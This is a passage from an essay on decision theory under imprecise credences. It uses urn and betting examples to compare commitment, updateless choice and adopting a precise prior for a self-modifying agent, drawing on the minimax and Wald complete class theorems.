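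In the urn case, however, the extra step isn't enough if Alice picks again after learning the urn. Suppose she breaks ties by applying the maximin rule to her updated credal set. If the urn is X, she declines to bet, which fits the plan of betting only on Y. If the urn is Y, she also declines, which fits the plan of betting only on X. Both plans were undominated beforehand, and so permitted, but together her choices amount to never betting. To prevent this, she has to settle on one plan before she learns the urn, or pick by a method that selects the same plan after either result.

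Applying maximality to plans can also forbid things that have nothing to do with refusing information. In an example from the same discussion, a friend will donate $1,000 to AI alignment research, or $2,000 if you praise the idea and nothing if you criticize it. The members of your credal set disagree about whether such donations do good or harm. Let v be the value of each $1,000 under a given member. You look into the question and have an even chance of finding a consideration that raises v by a small amount d or one that lowers it by d. If you say nothing in either case, the donation is worth v on average. If you praise the idea after good news and criticize it after bad news, it is worth

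½ × 2(v + d) + ½ × 0 = v + d.

Every member prefers this plan to silence, even though the members will still disagree about the donation after either piece of news. (This doesn't mean you should look into it in the first place, since research has other effects that are hard to judge.)

Another comment raises an awkward case in which your further principle ranks silence first, unconditional praise second and the conditional plan last. Maximality excludes silence because the conditional plan is better under every member of your credal set. You then choose unconditional praise, even though your principle ranks it below silence and your credal set can't rank the two. The reply is that *Winning isn't enough* had assumed the further principle would favour only plans that maximality permits, and that it isn't obvious what to do when it favours others. Maximin can't cause this problem if you apply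 it to plans beforehand, because a plan that is worse than another under every member can't have the highest minimum (provided the credal set includes its endpoints).

### What it takes to keep a commitment

Making a plan does not by itself remove the refusal, because the maximin agent will want to abandon the plan. Once she learns that the urn is X, she thinks the bet might be worth −1, and she would pay any fee below 1 to get out of it. Yet if she had known that she would hear the result, she would have paid any fee below 1 in advance to be held to the bet. A commitment therefore doesn't help her if she can cancel it for less than 1.

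The simplest solution is to place the bet before she hears which urn it is. This works because her best plan doesn't depend on the result. In Siniscalchi's example her best plan does depend on it, so she would have to leave conditional instructions with someone who won't let her change them. Paying for ignorance also binds her, but crudely. It stops her from switching by withholding the news that would make her switch, so she can't use the news either. In Siniscalchi's example, ignorance guarantees her only a 1/3 chance of winning, while binding instructions guarantee 2/3.

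The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can keep to a plan without outside help. His resolute chooser carries out a plan because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. In the urn case, she learns that the urn is X and bets as planned, although she could still decline. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* describes an experiment that sorts people who depart from expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated choosers, so researchers at least look for resolute choice in real behaviour.

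Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that a plan can't by itself give an agent a reason to follow it. His character Sally has an imprecise credence about rain and cares only about money. She turns down one bet and plans to accept another. When the second bet comes, her beliefs about rain and the monetary consequences of accepting or rejecting it are the same as if she had never been offered the first. If she could reasonably reject the second bet on its own, Elga sees no reason why she must accept it now. She might dislike breaking plans, but then she would care about something besides money. Without that dislike, a rule against breaking plans has no more authority over her than a rule against breaking mirrors.

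The same objection applies in the urn case. Under the maximin rule, a stranger who knows just as much about the marbles as the resolute agent, but is only ever offered the bet on urn X, should decline it. The resolute agent accepts that bet, and can point out that she would also have bet on Y. Whether this should still matter to her once the coin has picked X is the same dispute about consequentialism that the infra-Bayesian update raises.

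External binding avoids Elga's objection because it leaves the agent no later choice to justify. Clifton and DiGiovanni make a related point about Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view of rationality, on which a person at two times is two decision-makers. On this view, the later one arguably has no duty to avoid what the earlier one regards as a sure loss. The earlier one should still bind the later one if she can.

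An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure could also adopt updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent evaluates whole policies by the beliefs it had before making any observations, and uses an observation only to look up the action its policy assigns to it. In the urn case, such an agent would apply the maximin rule to the four plans with its original credal set and choose to always bet. When it learned that the urn was X, it would not re-evaluate the bet, so it would have no new preference to resist. A sophisticated maximin agent that expects to face the urn case would want to rewrite itself this way if doing so cost less than 1.

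### Does refusing information discredit ambiguity aversion?

If commitment removes the refusal, the agent may dislike something other than the information itself. Economists have argued about this since Al-Najjar and Weinstein claimed in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that information aversion and similar behaviour discredit the view that ambiguity aversion is rational. They set out the argument in detail in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. They count a choice as rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone explains its implications to her. They think that a statistician who chose not to look at all the available data "should feel rather embarrassed". They also find the refusal strange because ambiguity is supposed to represent a lack of reliable information, which one would expect to make information more valuable.

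Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the defence that the agent is only trying to commit herself. A commitment in a game can change what an opponent does, and someone who flushes away her cigarettes is guarding against an urge she can't reason away. But in their view, an agent's way of representing uncertainty is something she made up to help her think, and she can change it if she dislikes the choices it leads to.

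They also argue that keeping to a plan has absurd consequences. Suppose an agent with Ellsberg's urn can pay 3 for a prize of 10 if the marble is yellow. Whether or not she pays, if the marble is not yellow, she will then choose between a prize of 10 on red and a prize of 10 on blue. If she pays, her best plan is to choose blue, since she will then win on any blue or yellow marble, which is worth 20/3 − 3, or about 3.67. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to choose red, which is worth 10/3, or about 3.33. She therefore pays and plans to choose blue. If the price had been 4, she would have kept her money and chosen red. So once she knows that the marble isn't yellow, her choice between red and blue depends on an unrecoverable cost, which basic economics teaches people to ignore.

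Siniscalchi replies that the refusal doesn't show an aversion to information. An agent who learns whether the marble is yellow gains information but loses the ability to carry out her present plan, so by refusing she gives up the information and keeps that ability. He compares her to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2, and who may well dislike risk but accept it for the higher average. To test whether an agent dislikes information itself, one would have to offer her the same plans with and without it. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, both bets win if the marble is yellow, so the information would be worthless even to an agent who could commit.

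He also rejects the contrast with cigarettes, arguing that an agent who disliked her way of choosing could get rid of it as easily as the smoker gets rid of her cigarettes. If she still has the same preferences after thinking it over, critics who object to her inconsistency are only expressing their own tastes. He answers the objection about sunk costs by saying that theories that keep an agent to her plan are meant to let past choices matter, though he has some misgivings about those theories. His title refers to the choice he thinks everyone in the field faces. A theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what is still possible, or guarantee dynamic consistency, but it can't fully do all three.

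Siniscalchi is right that the refusal is not a dislike of information. In the urn case, a maximin agent choosing between plans in advance is indifferent between betting without learning the urn and learning it and betting anyway. But his test of rationality is too easy to pass, because he treats any preference that survives reflection as beyond criticism, as long as it is transitive and doesn't lead to strictly dominated choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reasonably ask why an agent should need protection from a later self who has the same goals and better evidence. They conclude that she should give up ambiguity aversion, but this doesn't follow, because an agent who is free to change how she thinks about uncertainty is also free to change how she makes the later choice.

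The example with the yellow prize shows a drawback of that change. The committed agent chooses blue because blue and the yellow prize together gave her a known 2/3 chance of winning. After she hears "not yellow", that reason no longer applies, but she still has to act on it.

### What the agent has to foresee

The result about commitment covers only the evidence and options included in the agent's plan. Suppose she has committed to betting on either urn, and someone unexpectedly announces that urn X holds only white marbles. If the coin has picked X, following her plan will certainly lose her 1. A better plan would have allowed for the announcement, but she didn't know it was possible. She could allow herself to reconsider whenever something surprises her, but if she then applies the maximin rule to her updated credal set, she may bring back the reversal that the commitment was meant to prevent.

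Unexpected offers are just as difficult. Suppose that after she learns the urn is X, someone offers her the earlier bet that wins 4 on black and loses 1 on white. The bet is worth 5q − 1 on X and would be worth 4 − 5q on Y. If she would have received the offer on either urn, a plan of always accepting it is worth 1.5 under every member of her credal set, so she should accept. If she would have received it only on X, the plan is worth ½(5q − 1), which might be −0.5, so she should decline. To act as she would have planned, she needs to know whether she would have received the offer if the coin had picked Y.

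Finding the best plan can also be hard. With two acts and n possible results there are 2ⁿ plans, which is more than a million for twenty results. A precise agent doesn't have to compare them all, because she can find the best act for each result separately. A maximin agent generally can't do this, because which member of her credal set is worst for a plan depends on the acts the plan assigns to all the results. A reply in the discussion of *Winning isn't enough* defends the plan-based rule as a standard for ideal agents, while conceding that it takes some extra computation. The reply also expresses doubt that agents with limited computing power would do better, by the standards that favour imprecise beliefs, if they picked a rough precise prior and tried to optimize with it.

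The agent also has to make her plan early enough. If she first thinks about the problem after learning that the urn is X, declining is the maximin choice, so that is the plan she would commit to.

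## Would a self-improving agent have reason to adopt a precise prior?

An agent that can rewrite itself has at least two ways to stop refusing free information. It can bind itself to a plan, or it can replace its credal set with a single probability function and maximize expected utility, so that Good's theorem applies. Which is better depends on how the agent rates the possible results using its original credal set and decision rule.

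### Choosing a successor for the urn case

Suppose the maximin agent expects to face the urn case and can first choose what kind of agent will face it. As before, q is the probability of black if the urn is X, and can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent predicts what each possible successor will do, calculates the expected value of that behaviour under every member of its own present credal set, and judges that successor by the lowest value.

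| Choice | What the agent or its successor does | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unchanged and learn the urn | Declines on both urns | 0 |
| Stay unchanged and pay 0.1 not to learn it | Bets | 0.9 |
| Commit to betting | Bets on both urns | 1 |
| Become precise with q = 1/2 | Bets on both urns | 1 |
| Become precise with q = 1 | Bets only on X | −0.5 |

Becoming precise with q = 1/2 is exactly as good as commitment. Becoming precise with q = 1 is the worst choice in the table, although that successor would never pay to avoid free information. The successor thinks its plan is worth 1.5, but the agent choosing it can't rule out that all the black marbles are in Y, in which case the successor loses 1 whenever the coin picks X and never wins anything.

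A precise successor bets on X if its q is above 1/4 and on Y if its q is below 3/4, so any q between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees a payoff of 1. If the agent picked its successor's q at random, with every value equally likely, its expected payoff would be 0.75 under every member of its credal set, which is worse than paying 0.1 to avoid the information.

One advantage of precision over commitment is that nothing has to hold the successor to its plan. With q = 1/2, the successor values the bet at 1 on either urn and places it willingly. It also avoids Elga's objection to plans, because it never has to follow a plan that it wouldn't adopt afresh. Changing its prior may be the only way the agent can bind itself.

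But an agent that can rewrite its prior can probably rewrite its updating rule too. An infra-Bayesian successor that starts with the plan of always betting also guarantees 1. It keeps the whole credal set and has no incentive to back out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes learning agents of this type. The title's comparison is on worst-case robustness, which infra-Bayesian agents are designed for, so it doesn't settle which kind of agent is better in general.

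### A case where precision costs something

An urn holds black and white marbles in an unknown proportion, and the probability of drawing black, q, can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent can guess the colour of a drawn marble and win 1 if it is right, or take a sure 0.45. Either guess could have an expected value of 0, so a maximin agent that can't randomize takes the 0.45.

Every precise successor guesses, because whatever its q is, it gives one of the colours a probability of at least 1/2 and so values a guess at 0.5 or more. But the agent choosing the successor has to allow for an urn in which every marble is the other colour, so the guess guarantees 0. Becoming precise would therefore lower the agent's guaranteed value from 0.45 to 0.

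If the agent can randomize, it can choose its guess by flipping a fair coin. It then wins with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn, which beats the sure 0.45. A precise successor with q = 1/2 values black, white and the coin equally, so it matches this guarantee only if it breaks ties by flipping the coin. If it always names black when indifferent, its guarantee is 0. A successor with any other q names the colour it thinks is more likely, so its guarantee is also 0.

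Suppose the maximin agent's coin toss selects black and the 0.45 is still on offer. The agent now compares 0.45 with a guess that might be worth 0, and takes the 0.45. It gets the 0.5 only if it can't reconsider after the toss, for example because a machine tosses the coin and enters the guess. A precise successor with q = 1/2 doesn't need the machine, because it still values the guess at 0.5 after the toss. So in this version, a precise successor that breaks ties by coin does better than a maximin agent that can't bind itself.

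### Least favourable priors

The best general argument for precision comes from the minimax theorem. A least favourable prior is the member of the credal set under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. In the urn case, the best plan under q is worth

V(q) = max(1, 2q − 0.5, 1.5 − 2q).

This is 1 for q from 1/4 to 3/4 and rises to 1.5 at either end, so every q from 1/4 to 3/4 is least favourable. In the colour case, the only least favourable prior is q = 1/2. Priors near 0 or 1 are more favourable because an agent that is nearly sure of the colour would expect to win.

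By the minimax theorem, under certain conditions,

max over plans of [ min over p of EU(plan, p) ] = min over p of [ max over plans of EU(plan, p) ],

where p ranges over the credal set and EU(plan, p) is the plan's expected utility under p. The left side is the most that the agent can guarantee, and the right side is the value of the best plan under a least favourable prior.

Suppose both sides equal V. Let a* be a plan with the best guarantee and p* a least favourable prior. Then a* is worth at least V under every prior in the credal set, including p*. No plan is worth more than V under p*, so a* is worth exactly V there and is among the best plans for a precise agent with that prior. Any plan the maximin agent would commit to is therefore also optimal for some precise agent.

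*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives a version for finitely many states of the world, and notes that it fails if the agent can't randomize. In the colour case, for example, an agent without a coin can guarantee at most 0.45, but under every prior some guess is worth at least 0.5, so taking the 0.45 isn't the best choice under any prior.

The version in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* requires the credal set to be convex. If the set for the colour case contained only q = 0 and q = 1, the coin would still guarantee 0.5. But each member would assign probability 1 to one colour, so the best plan under either would have expected winnings of 1, and the two sides would differ again. The agent could fix this by adding every weighted average of the two members, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points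 out doesn't change a plan's worst case. It would then adopt the prior q = 1/2, which was not in its original credal set.

Statisticians rely on the same connection. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) identifies the maximin solution with the best rule under the least favourable prior whenever the two sides are equal. The converse can fail, because several plans may be tied as best under that prior, and a precise agent may pick one with a poor guarantee. With q = 1/4 in the urn case, always betting and betting only on Y are both worth 1 to the successor, but the second guarantees only −0.5. An agent adopting a prior for this problem should therefore choose one well inside the range.

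### Wald's complete class theorem

A similar argument applies even to agents that aren't pessimistic. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that under weak conditions an agent loses nothing by considering only plans that are best under some prior, because for any other plan, at least one of these does as well or better in every possible state. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the converse, that every undominated plan is best under some prior or is a limit of plans that are.

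The urn case needs only two states, because the value of each plan changes in a straight line between them.

| Plan | All black marbles in X | All black marbles in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 1 | 1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only on X | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only on Y | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Each row gives a point, with the first column as x and the second as y. By randomizing between plans, the agent can also reach every point in the area the four points enclose. The undominated points lie on the upper right edge of this area, which consists of two segments that meet at "always bet". The segment to "bet only on X" lies on the line 3x + y = 4, and the segment to "bet only on Y" lies on x + 3y = 4.

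The coefficients give the priors. Dividing the first equation by 4 gives a weight of 3/4 to the state in which all the black marbles are in X, so every point on that segment is best under q = 3/4. Likewise, every point on the other segment is best under q = 1/4. "Always bet", the corner between them, is best under every q from 1/4 to 3/4. "Never bet" isn't on either segment, and no prior makes it best.

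These results need assumptions about compactness and continuity that don't always hold. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) calls these assumptions strong and reports that many authors have had to extend the idea of a prior to go beyond them. It also warns that a plan that is best under some prior may still be dominated. For instance, a successor that is certain the marble is black is indifferent between guessing black and guessing black with a consolation prize if the marble is white. With finitely many states, an agent can avoid this by adopting a prior that gives every state positive probability.

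Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't favour a precise successor over a committed one. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows Wald's approach will always choose as if maximizing expected utility, even if she uses the maximin rule and her preferences don't fit expected utility theory. An observer who watched the committed agent carry out its plan could not tell that it had a credal set.

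*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) finds the same thing in financial markets. James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang had shown in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse investor might refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. They assumed she knows the price when she trades. Greinecker and Kuzmics instead have her place limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell if the price reaches a certain level. Her behaviour is then indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximizer's.

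It is easy to see why if there are only two possible prices. Suppose an asset pays 1 if the marble in the colour case is black, and its price will be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, whatever is in the urn. An investor who waits for the price won't buy at 0.4 or sell at 0.6, since either trade might lose money. But if she leaves orders to do both, she can expect

½(q − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − q) = 0.1

under every member of her credal set. A precise investor with q = 1/2 would place the same orders. The ambiguity-averse investor gets the benefit by deciding before she sees the price, and her opinion about the marble hasn't changed.

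### Which prior should it adopt?

A least favourable prior depends on the decision as well as on the evidence. Suppose the agent will be offered the bet only if the coin picks X. Accepting is worth ½(4q − 1), which could be as low as −0.5, so declining gives the best guarantee and the least favourable priors run from 0 to 1/4. But the successor with q = 1/2, which was ideal for the urn case, accepts. If the offer comes only on Y, the least favourable priors run from 3/4 to 1, so no single q suits both problems.

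One answer is that the agent should treat everything it might ever face as a single decision problem. If it knows that it will face one of these two problems, with equal probability, then a plan of accepting in both is worth

½ × ½(4q − 1) + ½ × ½(3 − 4q) = 0.5

under every member, and q = 1/2 is suitable again. The minimax theorem could in principle supply one prior for the agent's whole future. But the agent would have to know which problems might arise and how likely each was, and with that much foresight it could also write a complete plan.

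Precision looks computationally attractive because a maximin agent generally has to compare whole plans and a precise agent doesn't. But a maximin agent that can randomize doesn't have to go through the plans one by one. With two acts and twenty possible results, it only has to find twenty numbers, the probability of betting after each result. Linear programming can find the combination with the best guarantee, provided the agent's credal set has a manageable number of corners (members that aren't averages of other members). The same calculation also produces a least favourable prior. So by the time the agent knows which prior to adopt, it already has the plan that the prior was meant to help it find.

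In larger problems the calculation may be intractable, as it can be for robust Markov decision processes without rectangular sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this question for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The agent must also learn which credal set describes the options. An agent that can't solve such a problem could still act on a rough precise prior, but it would have no proof that the prior gave it a good guarantee.

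The most practical argument for a precise prior is that it lets the agent respond to evidence its plan left out. If someone unexpectedly announces that urn X holds only white marbles, a precise successor can condition on the announcement and decline the bet on X, which an agent committed to its plan would still place. Epstein and Le Breton's theorem also supports precision, since an agent that must stay consistent whatever it learns needs a single probability function if it meets the theorem's other conditions.

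But "q = 1/2" doesn't specify a complete prior, because there are eleven ways to split the black marbles between the urns, and many priors over these splits give a probability of 1/2 to drawing black from urn X. Suppose that someone unexpectedly draws a marble from X, shows that it is black and puts it back. The agent then has to decide about the original bet.

| Successor's prior | Probability of black on X after the draw | Value of the bet if the urn is Y |
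|---|---|---|
| Certain of an even split | 0.5 | 1 |
| All eleven splits equally likely | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All ten in X or all ten in Y, equally likely | 1 | −1 |

All three successors would have bet on both urns without this evidence, so all three guaranteed 1 in the urn case. Now the third declines the bet on Y, while the other two take it. The first also could not condition on the announcement that X is all white, because it gave that a probability of 0. A prior chosen for its guarantee in the foreseen problem determines what the successor will do after a surprise, but the guarantee is no reason to expect that the successor will choose well.

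Some surprises involve possibilities that the agent had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* compares two ways an agent with a committed plan can handle them. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan, which is consistent but clearly bad if the possibility matters. An open-minded agent revises its prior to include the possibility, then follows the plan that the new prior implies it should have made at the outset. The agent can't make this revision by conditioning, because the old prior didn't include the possibility. A precise agent therefore has to choose a new prior, just as an imprecise one has to choose a new credal set.

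### Behaving as if precise

Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Winning isn't enough*, debated the complete class theorem online with a critic who writes as Kaarel. Kaarel thinks that this and similar theorems support maximizing expected utility, and that nothing comparable supports using a credal set with maximality. DiGiovanni answers that the theorem shows only that an undominated policy fits some prior. It doesn't identify the prior, and it doesn't show that an agent with imprecise beliefs will choose a dominated policy.

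Kaarel replies that this gives the credal set very little role. If a permissive rule is detailed enough to determine how the agent behaves, that behaviour either matches some precise agent's or is dominated. In the first case, the difference from expected utility theory seems purely psychological. DiGiovanni accepts that some rules for credal sets can be described afterwards as maximizing expected utility under one member. In his view, the agent's problem is that different members recommend different policies and it has no reason to believe one member over the rest. It can still compare decision rules by the principles they satisfy, such as avoiding dominated policies.

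They also disagreed about whether the maximin rule can be described in this way. Kaarel grants something close to it for a single choice, if the credal set is convex and the agent can randomize, but denies it for preferences and for choices made in sequence. His argument uses small bonuses and can be applied to the colour case. Suppose the agent earns an extra 0.01 if it names a colour itself instead of letting a coin choose. A maximin agent prefers the coin to naming black, because the coin is worth 0.5 and naming black is worth only 0.01 in the worst case. It prefers the coin to naming white for the same reason. No precise agent would make both choices, because naming black is worth q + 0.01 and naming white is worth 1 − q + 0.01. These average 0.51, so at least one of them is worth more than the coin.

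If the two offers are equally likely, the maximin agent gets 0.5 by taking the coin every time, but could have had 0.51 by naming whichever colour it was offered. Kaarel is right that no single prior fits the agent's behaviour. But its mistake is the familiar one of choosing after it learns which offer it has. If it had committed beforehand, it would have planned to name the colour both times. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* makes the same distinction in statistics, between judging a whole decision rule by its worst case before seeing the data and judging each act by its worst case afterwards.

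Kaarel also objects that a credal set wide enough to matter makes almost everything permissible under maximality and makes every option look disastrous under maximin. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes agents are entitled to more guidance than their evidence may provide. In the urn case, maximality applied to plans does rule out only one of the four. Maximin does better there because it selects a plan that guarantees 1, but such a plan exists only because the uncertainties about the two urns cancel out.

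If the difference between a committed agent and a precise one is purely psychological, so that they would behave identically, an agent choosing a successor has no reason to sacrifice anything to make it precise. But their different beliefs start to matter when something unforeseen happens, and a complete class theorem for the original problem doesn't cover that.

### Elga's bets and permissive agents

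An agent that uses a permissive rule might want to rewrite itself even if it has nothing to learn. Elga describes two bets on some claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that it will be offered A and then immediately B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if its probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, maximality lets it turn down each bet and end up with nothing. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would turn down both, and concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

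Elga considers several ways to rescue credal sets. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its interval, 0.45, and would then take both bets. But if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, Elga doesn't see how it could fix exact betting odds. Another proposal is that turning down A narrows the agent's interval to [0.6, 0.8], so that it wants B. But by the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it will rain. Elga's objection to the midpoint rule would also apply to a least favourable prior if the agent treated that prior as its real opinion about the evidence. The objection is less damaging if the prior is only a tool for carrying out a plan, since the odds then come partly from the decision.

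Elga counts maximin among the rules that allow the agent to refuse both bets, and a maximin agent does refuse each bet considered alone. But if the agent uses sophisticated choice and counts its total winnings, it will take both. It can predict that it will take B if it has taken A, to make sure of the $5, and refuse B if it has refused A, so it takes A.

A permissive agent has more reason to change, but its credal set doesn't determine which successor it should choose. A precise successor takes only A if its probability for H is below 0.4, only B if it is above 0.6, and both if it is in between. Taking only A is best under the member that gives H a probability of 0.2, where it is worth $10, while taking only B is best under the member that gives H a probability of 0.7, where it is worth $7.50. In the urn case, Mrs. Black would make the successor certain that the black marbles are in X, and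 Mr. White would make it certain that they are in Y. Under every member, becoming precise with that member's own probabilities is at least as good as any other option. But a precise successor chosen by one member may do badly under another, so maximality permits many precise successors, and commitments too, without requiring any.

*Why Not Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can make contracts with one another. It argues that they will tend to make contracts that complete the agent's preferences, so that it ends up maximizing utility. The argument covers incomplete preferences in general, including those produced by a credal set with maximality. Mrs. Black and Mr. White could both gain by agreeing always to bet, since each would expect 1 instead of the 0 they get if the committee declines on both urns. Any undominated contract lies on the edge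 of the area in Wald's graph and so corresponds to at least one prior. The members have to bargain over which contract to make, and the post acknowledges that bargaining might break down.

A commenter on the post disputes its main claims, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that reasoning of this kind is weaker than many AI researchers have assumed. It cites work by Thornley and by Petersen on agents with incomplete preferences, which can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. In Elga's case, an agent that has refused A should then take B, because refusing both bets is worse than taking both, which it could have done. It can see this without adopting a precise prior. In the urn case this rule isn't enough, and the agent also has to settle on one plan before it learns which urn is involved.

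### What each successor needs

| | Commit and keep the credal set | Adopt a precise prior |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The plan has to cover the evidence and offers that will arise | The agent needs it to find a prior with a good guarantee, but the successor can act without it |
| Randomizing | Not essential, but it can raise the guarantee | A suitable prior may not exist without it, and the successor may have to break ties at random |
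| Binding | Something must prevent reconsideration, unless the agent also changes its updating rule | The successor won't want to reconsider, but the agent must be able to change its beliefs without new evidence |
| Maximin rule | Guarantees as much as any successor can | At best guarantees the same |
| Maximality | Permits it | Permits it, with no agreement on the prior |

The maximin agent's choice can therefore depend on the cost of each kind of change. If binding itself to bet in the urn case costs 0.2 and changing its prior costs 0.1, it should adopt a precise prior with q near 1/2, which guarantees it 0.9. If the costs are reversed, it should bind itself to bet and keep its credal set. In the colour case without a coin, it should make neither change, since it will take the 0.45 anyway.
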